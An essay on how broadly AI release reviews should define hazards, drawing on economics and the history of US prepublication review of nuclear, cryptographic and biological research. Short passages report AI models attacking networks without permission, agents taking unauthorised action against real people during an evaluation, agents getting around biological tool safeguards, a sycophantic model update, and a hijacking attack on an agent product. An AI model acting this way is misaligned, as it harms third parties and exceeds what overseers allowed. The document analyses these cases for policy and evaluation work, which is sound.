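The gap is widest for specialised biological models, which researchers train on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. One of these might predict how a mutation changes a virus, but it can't write code for a cyberattack, so it would score close to zero on any cyber test. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues found no published third-party biosecurity assessment of such models. They say researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the capabilities they list as worrying, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, so the danger is partly a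 forecast.

A 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ computing operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Researchers have since built genomic models above that threshold, but the order no longer requires developers to report them because the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act does not fill the gap, because it exempts models used exclusively for scientific research.

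### Effort moves to what the review tests

Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer rewards only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce it with the dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to drill the basic skills that are tested.

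In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for whatever it can measure. Take the simplest case, in which the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all. The best rate of bonus for the first task is then

b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on the second task becomes as the worker does more of the first, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of the second. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should pay a bonus for the first task that is smaller than B₁, or sometimes no bonus. If working on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

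A release review can act like the bonus. Suppose a developer has ten safety staff, with x of them working on hacking and y on biology. It wants to maximise √x + √y, where the square roots reflect that each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. The best split is five and five. Now a government starts to review hacking only, which doubles the value of that work to the developer. The developer now wants to maximise 2√x + √y, which is largest when x is four times y, so it assigns eight people to hacking and two to biology.

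Measured by the square root of staff numbers, protection against hacking rises by 26% and protection against biological weapons falls by 37%. If both dangers matter equally, the public is about 5% worse off than before the review. The developer would need 25 staff, with 20 on hacking, to have five people on biology again.

This result depends on the developer's original priorities being right. If hacking is twice as important as biology, but the developer ignored this because the victims would be other people, eight and two is the right split and the review has corrected a mistake. The example also assumes a fixed number of staff, but a developer facing a demanding review might hire more.

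A narrow review also does less damage when one safeguard protects against several dangers. Better defences against jailbreaks, for example, make it harder to misuse a model for either hacking or biology. Suppose half of all work on hacking also counted towards biology. The developer would then do best to put all ten people on hacking, with or without the review, and biology would still get the equivalent of five people. A narrow review does the most damage when the neglected danger needs work of its own, such as tests of laboratory skill.

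There is little direct evidence that AI reviews draw developers' effort away from the dangers they don't check. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating, but the example may not apply to AI developers. Researchers who count benchmark questions have found very few on loss of control, which shows that the topic is neglected but not why. To show that a review had drawn effort away, someone would have to compare a developer's staffing before and after the review began.

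### Dangers that combine, or hide inside a category

A review can list a hazard category and still miss much of it. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute gave the models a goal but planted no route to it, so they had to invent techniques and repair their own tools.

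The two Astra models are evidently very capable hackers, though the simulation had no human defenders and a mistake in its router gave them a better starting position than UK AISI intended. But UK AISI had told them to attack, so the test did not measure whether they would attack a network without instructions. It also did not measure how much they would help a human criminal. A reviewer could reasonably consider both questions part of "cyber".

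UK AISI needed separate simulations, reported in September, to find that GPT-6 Astra also attacked without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute has also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations, in which staff were testing for a different danger.

The category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is even broader. Pannu and colleagues argue that reviewers of biological models should begin with capabilities that could lead to pandemics, because a contagious disease can spread without limit, while toxins and non-transmissible germs are "self-limited". That order is sensible, but it is misleading for reviewers to stop after pandemic capabilities and report that they have checked for CBRN. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, ricin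 is a toxin, and nerve agents are chemicals. A model could do badly on questions about viruses and still give someone useful help with any of these.

The same article has a good suggestion for catching more of the dangers within a category. Reviewers should test what a model can do, such as make a germ more transmissible, rather than how much it knows about each germ on an official list. A list is easy to follow, but it omits germs that biologists have yet to engineer, and Pannu and colleagues worry that it gives people an "unwarranted sense of security".

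Dangers can also arise when people combine systems that reviewers examine separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes how this could happen with specialised biological software. Such tools are hard for beginners, who have to pick the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results. A general-purpose agent might do all of this for them, even if it could not design a protein itself. Separate reviewers might approve both systems, having found that the agent was poor at biological design and that few people could use the tool.

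The brief also reports early experiments in which agents got around the safeguards built into individual tools. But most of its scenarios are still hypothetical, and the forum calls its list of risks preliminary. Reviewers also could not test every combination, because seven categories make 21 pairs even before counting groups of three. They would have to choose the few combinations for which someone can describe a plausible route to harm.

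### When people hear "reviewed" as "safe"

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's review.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

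In OpenAI's checks, the finished update did well on standard sets of questions and in a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, who were not the problem here. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process, and no test in that process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the update.

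The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's own decision-makers took good results on the existing tests as evidence about a problem those tests did not measure. The user trial may have been worse than no evidence, since a model that flatters people is likely to do well when they are asked whether they like it. The missing category was only part of the problem. The testers had noticed something, and giving their doubts more weight might have stopped the release even without a sycophancy test. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems of behaviour even when the evidence was a matter of judgment.

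The damage was much more visible with Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real people, apparently including children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

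Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The harm was therefore at least partly preventable, and a tester could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by asking Grok to alter a few photographs of consenting adults.

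Most of the lists that reviewers use for catastrophic risks would not have prompted anyone to test whether a model produces sexualised images, because such images are neither weapons nor cyberattacks. Even the EU Code of Practice leaves developers to decide whether child sexual abuse material is a systemic risk.

It is not yet clear what X or its AI company tested. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* announces an inquiry into that question, including whether X submitted a risk assessment before it added Grok's functions. There is also no evidence that a narrow review caused the failure, or that anyone trusted Grok because it had passed one. The case is better evidence that an everyday harm can reach an enormous number of people before regulators finish their work. Ofcom still had not ruled in its investigation in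 mid-October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### The case for a narrow review

The best reason to check fewer dangers is that hard problems take time to investigate. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre, CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. After more analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites.

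Reviewers with only a day for each of several dangers would probably have stopped when the flaws looked harmless. But the team succeeded by combining expertise in conventional computer security and in AI agents, so its success does not show that every reviewer should stay within one discipline. Much of the work also took place after OpenAI had released the product, so a shorter list of dangers would not, by itself, have given the team enough time before release.

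Testing one hazard in depth can also show that a model is less dangerous than it first appears. When SecureBio tested an unreleased model with its biological content filters switched off, the model beat every human expert on written questions and was among the best AI systems tested. On practical computer tasks, including designing proteins with specialised tools, it did well but was no better than other frontier models. A quick review based only on the written questions would have made the model look like a bigger advance than it was.

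Building good tests takes scarce experts. UK AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, with help from SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A small institute that tried to build equally good tests for six dangers, and to replace each one once models could solve it, would probably fail at most of them.

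However, the extra depth brings diminishing returns. OpenAI had already judged in September that GPT-6 Astra was at its Critical level for hacking, so Zero Energy mainly confirmed that such models were extremely dangerous if misused. It still helped defenders, because it prompted the National Cyber Security Centre to warn companies to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. But a reviewer might have learned more about whether a model was safe to release by spending five months on a danger that nobody had examined.

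Running the test cost little compared with building it. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a dozen came to roughly $2,000. If reviewers share their tests, a small institute can cover more dangers than it has the staff to study in depth. This works less well for dangers whose tests require people in a laboratory or long conversations with volunteers.

Narrow reviews are also faster, though by less than their defenders might expect, because separate teams in a broader review can test for different dangers at the same time. If the hacking tests take three weeks and the biology tests take two, a review that includes both can still take three, provided the developer has enough engineers to help both teams.

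False alarms are a more serious problem. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, a review with one test delays one safe model in ten, and a review with five independent tests delays 41% of them. Reviewers can reduce these delays by checking any worrying result with a second, different test before they hold up a release. If each second test also wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the review delays only about 5% of safe models. The second tests take time, but reviewers need them only for models that the first tests flag.

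A review limited to hacking ability also gives officials much less room to punish opinions. A government that can review a model for "harm to society" might use that power against a chatbot that criticises the government. China's standard, which has a category for violations of "core socialist values", shows that this worry is realistic. Computer Weekly reported that Musk complained of censorship even over the Grok investigation, which concerned images that may be illegal.

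A short list only partly protects against abuse, though. The cyber order's narrow scope did not prevent the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, after what SecureBio describes as informal, back-channel talks. Leaving a danger out can also be political, since a government may prefer not to know whether a popular product discriminates. Precise definitions and published reasons would probably restrain officials more than a shorter list would. A test for non-consensual sexual images, for example, is much harder to abuse than a test for content that is bad for society.

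Finally, a reviewer is easier to hold to account for one job than for ten. If a model that passed a cyber review turns out to be able to shut down hospitals, it is clear which agency to question. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives this some support. In it, an employer does best to make one worker responsible for each task, and to put easily measured tasks in a different job from those that are hard to measure. By analogy, one team could test hacking ability against strict numerical thresholds, while another studied manipulation or loss of control with a guaranteed budget and more room for judgment.

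But this is an argument for several narrow reviewers rather than one who leaves every other danger unchecked. Someone would also need to examine dangers that fall between the reviewers' areas, such as an agent that helps a beginner use biological software.

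## How did earlier reviews of science before publication set their scope?

Since 1940, American scientists and officials have reviewed dangerous research before it spreads. They have screened patent applications, papers on nuclear fission, work on cryptography and experiments on viruses. Some reviews defined their scope by subject, others by technique, by a list of organisms or by the harm that might follow. Several missed important work that fell just outside the definition.

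### Fission papers in 1940

Physicists learned in January 1939 that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that this could lead to a bomb and asked colleagues in America and Europe to stop publishing results on chain reactions. The historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how close he came to succeeding. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and did not want to lose the credit. In April the team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

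A formal review came a year later. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to control what American journals published. He was mainly concerned about uranium. But according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the American bomb project, the new Reference Committee covered "all fields of possible military interest" and had subcommittees for particular subjects. Breit chaired the first, on fission.

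When a journal editor was unsure whether to print a paper, the editor sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it among the subcommittee's members and passed on their decision. Participation was voluntary. To make withholding a paper less of a sacrifice, Breit said he expected to publish it eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

Szilard and his friends had already kept several important results out of print. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists later got this wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Louis Turner, at Princeton, held back a paper predicting that uranium in a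 reactor would turn into a new element capable of fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb.

But on June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. That was the first step in the process Turner had described. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and had not seen the connection with fission, so they might not have thought a ban on fission papers applied to them. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support for his scheme. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled everything that American journals published on fission.

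Smyth called the arrangement very successful. During the war TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and said the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. It is hard to know how well the committee would have handled a normal flow of papers, because most physicists soon went into war work and stopped submitting them. The committee also had no control over foreign journals, and its success in keeping fission research out of American ones alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. He noticed the absence in 1942 and wrote to Stalin to warn him that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

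### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, "restricted data" broadly means all data on making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Because the definition depends only on the subject, the government interprets it to cover a bomb design that a physicist works out alone at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first.

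This law covers much more than Breit's committee did, but it is hard to enforce against people who can do the physics themselves. The government had published Smyth's history partly to show bomb scientists what they could safely say. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania extrapolated well beyond that history in seminars and compiled their notes for publication in early 1946.

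American courts are also reluctant to approve prior restraints, which are orders that forbid a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

Eight years later, the *Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. People outside the government sent the draft to officials, who sued under the Atomic Energy Act. In March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would infringe the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

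Warren's order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The *Progressive* then published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government can treat an idea as secret when a private citizen has worked it out from public sources, so the limits of the law are still uncertain.

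### Patents under secrecy orders

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for making the invention public. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first refer an application to the defence agencies if disclosing it "might be detrimental" to national security. If an agency then decides that disclosure "would be detrimental", it can recommend a secrecy order.

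Patent staff decide which applications to refer mainly by consulting a list of sensitive technologies. Officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force compiled the 1971 edition, the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List*, with help from NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the NSA, and it was confidential at the time. The government has not released its current criteria, so the public does not know the system's actual scope, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* notes. AI developers face a similar problem with the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409.

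According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2017* (2017), 5,784 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2017. In the previous 12 months, the government had imposed 132 new orders, including 39 on private inventors, and lifted only 28. At that rate, clearing the existing orders would take about 200 years. A year later the total was 5,792, the highest in more than two decades. Substrate Hub's *Patent Suppression Cross-Reference*, an anonymous web page, gives 6,543 for 2025. That would fit the trend, but the page misdates an earlier total, so its figure needs confirmation.

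The second step depends mainly on two broad words, "detrimental" and "security". In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the standard was subjective and that the Patent Office could not challenge an agency's opinion. The committee gave the example of two Navy hull paints. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that a patent application for the Navy's wartime paint would deserve a secrecy order because it would tell readers exactly how to make the paint. Years later the Navy developed another paint to keep barnacles off hulls and marketed it commercially without any secrecy orders.

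Secrecy orders can also outlast the reason for them. The Air Force declassified a set of radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. When the committee wrote its report, no court had reviewed whether a particular order was appropriate.

The system screens only patent applications, so however thorough its secret list may be, it mostly covers people with a commercial reason to file. An inventor can avoid a secrecy order by publishing the idea and giving up the monopoly. USPTO rules also keep applications for inventions made outside the United States from going to the defence agencies.

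### The NSA and cryptography

In the mid-1970s, university researchers began to invent powerful new codes, work that mostly governments had done before. The NSA worried that published research would help other countries strengthen their codes and break American ones. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the leading researchers, tried to find out which areas he should avoid, but NSA staff would not tell him.

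Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the confrontations that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting papers on cryptography at its symposium might break export law. The society went ahead with the symposium. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee. He faced two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The government lifted the order within months, after public protests.

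Officials had less legal power than these threats suggested. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, complained publicly that the government had too little control over outside research. The agency therefore needed the researchers' cooperation.

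In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group first considered making researchers submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA, but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

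The group instead recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would decide which research areas to cover after consulting the technical societies. It would invite researchers to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and it would return them promptly, explaining any requested changes as far as it could. A researcher who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The researcher could publish even after an appeal.

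Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. He also feared that a voluntary system would become a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for more control.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and considered two of them (about 4%) a problem for national security. It resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The low number could mean that little research was dangerous, or that researchers with the most sensitive results did not submit them. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because a journal could be reviewing it at the same time. Wallerstein does not report that this happened.

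The NSA could also influence research through grant funding. The National Science Foundation agreed to let the agency comment on grant proposals in cryptography. In 1980 the foundation gave Leonard Adleman a grant on the condition that he tell it about any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. MIT objected to similar terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording.

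Cryptography was an unusually easy field to review. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work better than any other agency would have. Even so, the NSA's mandate covered the harm from publishing but not the harm from secrecy. Banks and other businesses needed strong codes to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so Wallerstein warned that too much secrecy could also damage national security.

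### Recombinant DNA and laboratory accidents

Biologists first worried about accidents. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. The following February, well over 100 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and researchers could also use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

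The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made it much easier to reach agreement in a few days. They could also point to an international treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force the next month. But the treaty set up no review of research, so nobody had the job of asking whether a safely conducted experiment might teach someone how to make a weapon.

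The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles in 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee helped write them and examined the most novel or hazardous projects, while committees at each university handled the rest. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH relaxed the rules over the following years.

An experiment's technique determined whether the guidelines applied. A laboratory had to check them if it put a new gene into a mild virus, but not if it grew an unmodified deadly one, although other safety rules might apply to that work.

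NIH is only now trying to correct this. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August and open for comment until October 19, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards and reducing the paperwork for low-risk research. According to NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026), the draft would cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease) and natural agents that cause human disease, as well as modified organisms. If adopted, the policy would still be about laboratory safety. Weapons and misuse come under separate rules, which the government started to write only after a scare over bird flu.

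### Bird flu and the 15 agents

In 2004, a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended reviewing research for potential misuse. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved discussion before anyone carried them out, such as making a germ more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in response, but did not require anyone to check proposals against the seven kinds.

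In 2011, with no such check in place, the biosecurity board saw two papers on H5N1 bird flu only after the teams had finished the experiments and submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

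In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The following March, it reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. The journals published both papers in full. The board had only poor options by the time it reviewed the papers, because Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference and censoring the paper would have done nothing about the new viruses in the laboratories.

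The government issued a policy that March to catch such work earlier. It covered federally funded research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1, anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, if the work was also likely to have one of seven effects similar to those in the Fink report. Making anthrax resistant to antibiotics would have needed a review, but doing the same to an unlisted bacterium would not.

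In 2013 the government proposed making research institutions responsible for reviewing the same 15 agents and seven types of study (Research Professional News, *Dual use research policy focuses on 15 agents and toxins*, 2013). The government adopted the policy in 2014. A biologist could check the short list in a minute, two biologists would nearly always agree on whether a project involved one of the agents, and thousands of harmless projects needed no further attention.

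### Horsepox

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper in *PLOS ONE* on how they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. They ordered pieces of its DNA from a commercial supplier and assembled them into a live virus, reportedly for about $100,000. They wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but smallpox is a close relative. Critics said the paper had given others a method they could adapt to bring back smallpox, which had been eradicated by 1980. Its defenders replied that scientists had already built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and that the smallpox genome was public. *PLOS ONE*'s own committee for such papers decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

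The American policy of 2012 would not have stopped the horsepox project. It covered seven kinds of experiment, including recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, but it applied only to 15 listed agents, which included smallpox but not horsepox. The list named agents that were dangerous to handle, but this experiment was dangerous because of what people could learn from it.

Adding horsepox to the list would not have brought the project under the policy, which applied only to institutions with American federal funding. The team worked at the University of Alberta in Canada with money from a private company. People often cite the case as an argument against lists, and it is a good one, but even a perfect definition of danger would not have closed this gap in jurisdiction.

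### From listing agents to describing functions

American officials had meanwhile tried a definition based on what a virus can do. After pausing some research on influenza and coronaviruses in 2014, they adopted a review in 2017 for experiments expected to create or use a "potential pandemic pathogen". Such a germ had to be likely both to spread very easily among people and to cause serious illness or death. Under this definition, officials no longer needed to predict which virus might cause the next pandemic.

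This definition proved too narrow. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) warned that focusing on germs that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could make reviewers overlook others with pandemic potential. A virus that kills only one in 200 of the people it infects might not seem highly virulent, but it could kill millions if it infected a billion.

The review also depended on officials to send it the right projects. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the federal panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It did not examine work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that NIH had helped fund. NIH officials maintained that this work did not meet the definition, while critics said it obviously should have. A small number of reviews is therefore weak evidence that little dangerous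 research was going on.

In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy that combined both methods. It covered a much longer list of agents and had a separate category for any germ that researchers might reasonably expect their work to make more capable of causing a pandemic. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to replace it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff understood the policy, describe it as introduced and "then quickly rescinded".

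Trump's order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that the order's list of outcomes resembled the lists in earlier policies. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, and they took more than 14 months.

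### The 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, drops the list of agents. It applies to any biological agent if an experiment seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
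- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". These can include harm to public health, farming or the economy, and the definition mentions information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself. A federally funded project like the horsepox synthesis would meet the last of the seven outcomes, and it could also meet the condition on consequences if reviewers thought people could learn from it how to make smallpox.

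The consequences are also much stricter. The government will not fund research that meets the full definition. If a project might meet it, the scientists and their institution must assess the risks and benefits, and a new independent board then recommends whether the government can fund it, normally within 90 days. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

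In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) enthusiastically welcomes the new US policy on gain-of-function research. He writes that it would now prohibit the bird flu experiments of Fouchier and Kawaoka, and he likes the separate review for uncertain cases because no list can cover everything that biologists might do. That is the strongest argument for describing functions, because the policy would already apply to a new virus that a scientist invented tomorrow.

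But such a description is harder to apply than a list. Reviewers can test whether a sample contains anthrax, but they have to predict whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of making a virus spread more easily, and experts will disagree. Some ordinary research also fits the seven outcomes. For example, scientists often change which species a human virus infects by adapting it to mice, so that they can test drugs against it. The condition about societal consequences should exempt most of this work from the funding ban, but it is the only condition that does, and its wording is vague.

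RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls for objective criteria so that reviewers reach consistent decisions. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will make the country less prepared for outbreaks. A scientist who fears a five-year ban might reasonably avoid a useful experiment that is probably allowed.

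Scientists are also the first to judge whether their own work meets the definition, and they must put their answer in writing. The independent board can audit up to 25% of the "no" answers. If it picks them at random, a scientist who wrongly answers "no" has at least a 75% chance of avoiding an audit each year, though the university or the funding agency might still notice the mistake.

The policy still leaves out a good deal. A private company with no federal funding is "strongly encouraged" to follow it but does not have to. A university that receives federal money must find and report dangerous projects paid for by others, but the funding ban does not apply to them. Work done entirely on a computer is also allowed, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A scientist could therefore use an AI model to design a more transmissible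 virus, and the policy would apply only when somebody proposed to make it. The White House science office has promised to set up a group to monitor this area.

The government announced the new system before it was running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave officials 90 days to create the independent board and 120 days to publish guidance, with deadlines in October and November 2026. Research that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until the board and the guidance are ready.

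The government still uses a list in a separate programme that regulates who can possess certain dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. As of 2024, this programme's law was the only overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable legal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). A list works better for this purpose because scientists who could go to prison for possessing a virus need to know exactly which viruses the law covers.

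### What former spies can publish

The loosest mandate applies to people who have worked for American intelligence agencies. CIA employees sign a lifelong agreement to submit their writing for review before they show it to a publisher. The review is meant to find classified information, but they must submit nearly anything they write about intelligence, including fiction and opinion articles, as well as work on other subjects on which they once saw secret material. The CIA can also object to a current employee's work that contains nothing secret if it might interfere with the agency's business or harm foreign relations.

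The NSA has similar rules. Its *Prepublication Review* exempts writing that has nothing to do with the agency or intelligence, and gives books about gardening, cooking, sports and crafts as examples. A retired analyst who has written a novel about a codebreaker, or a newspaper article criticising surveillance, would have to guess whether it needs approval, and it is always safest to assume that it does. The NSA allows itself up to 30 business days for a review but warns that it may take longer.

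Courts have given the agencies far more power over what former officials publish than the government had against the *Progressive*. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all of his earnings from it because he had broken his agreement. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials who argued that the rules were too vague, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

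The broad wording prevents the kind of gap that left horsepox uncovered, since almost any dangerous disclosure by a former officer is within scope. But it gives reviewers room to delay criticism of their own agency, and former officers have often accused them of doing so. Those accusations are hard to prove because the standard is vague enough to justify almost any objection.

### How a model differs from a paper

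The NSA accepts only a complete document in its "FULL and FINAL form". Reviewers of papers can require this because a finished paper contains the same words for every reader. An expert who reads every page sees everything in it, though they might still misunderstand it, as McMillan and Abelson misunderstood the importance of their own result.

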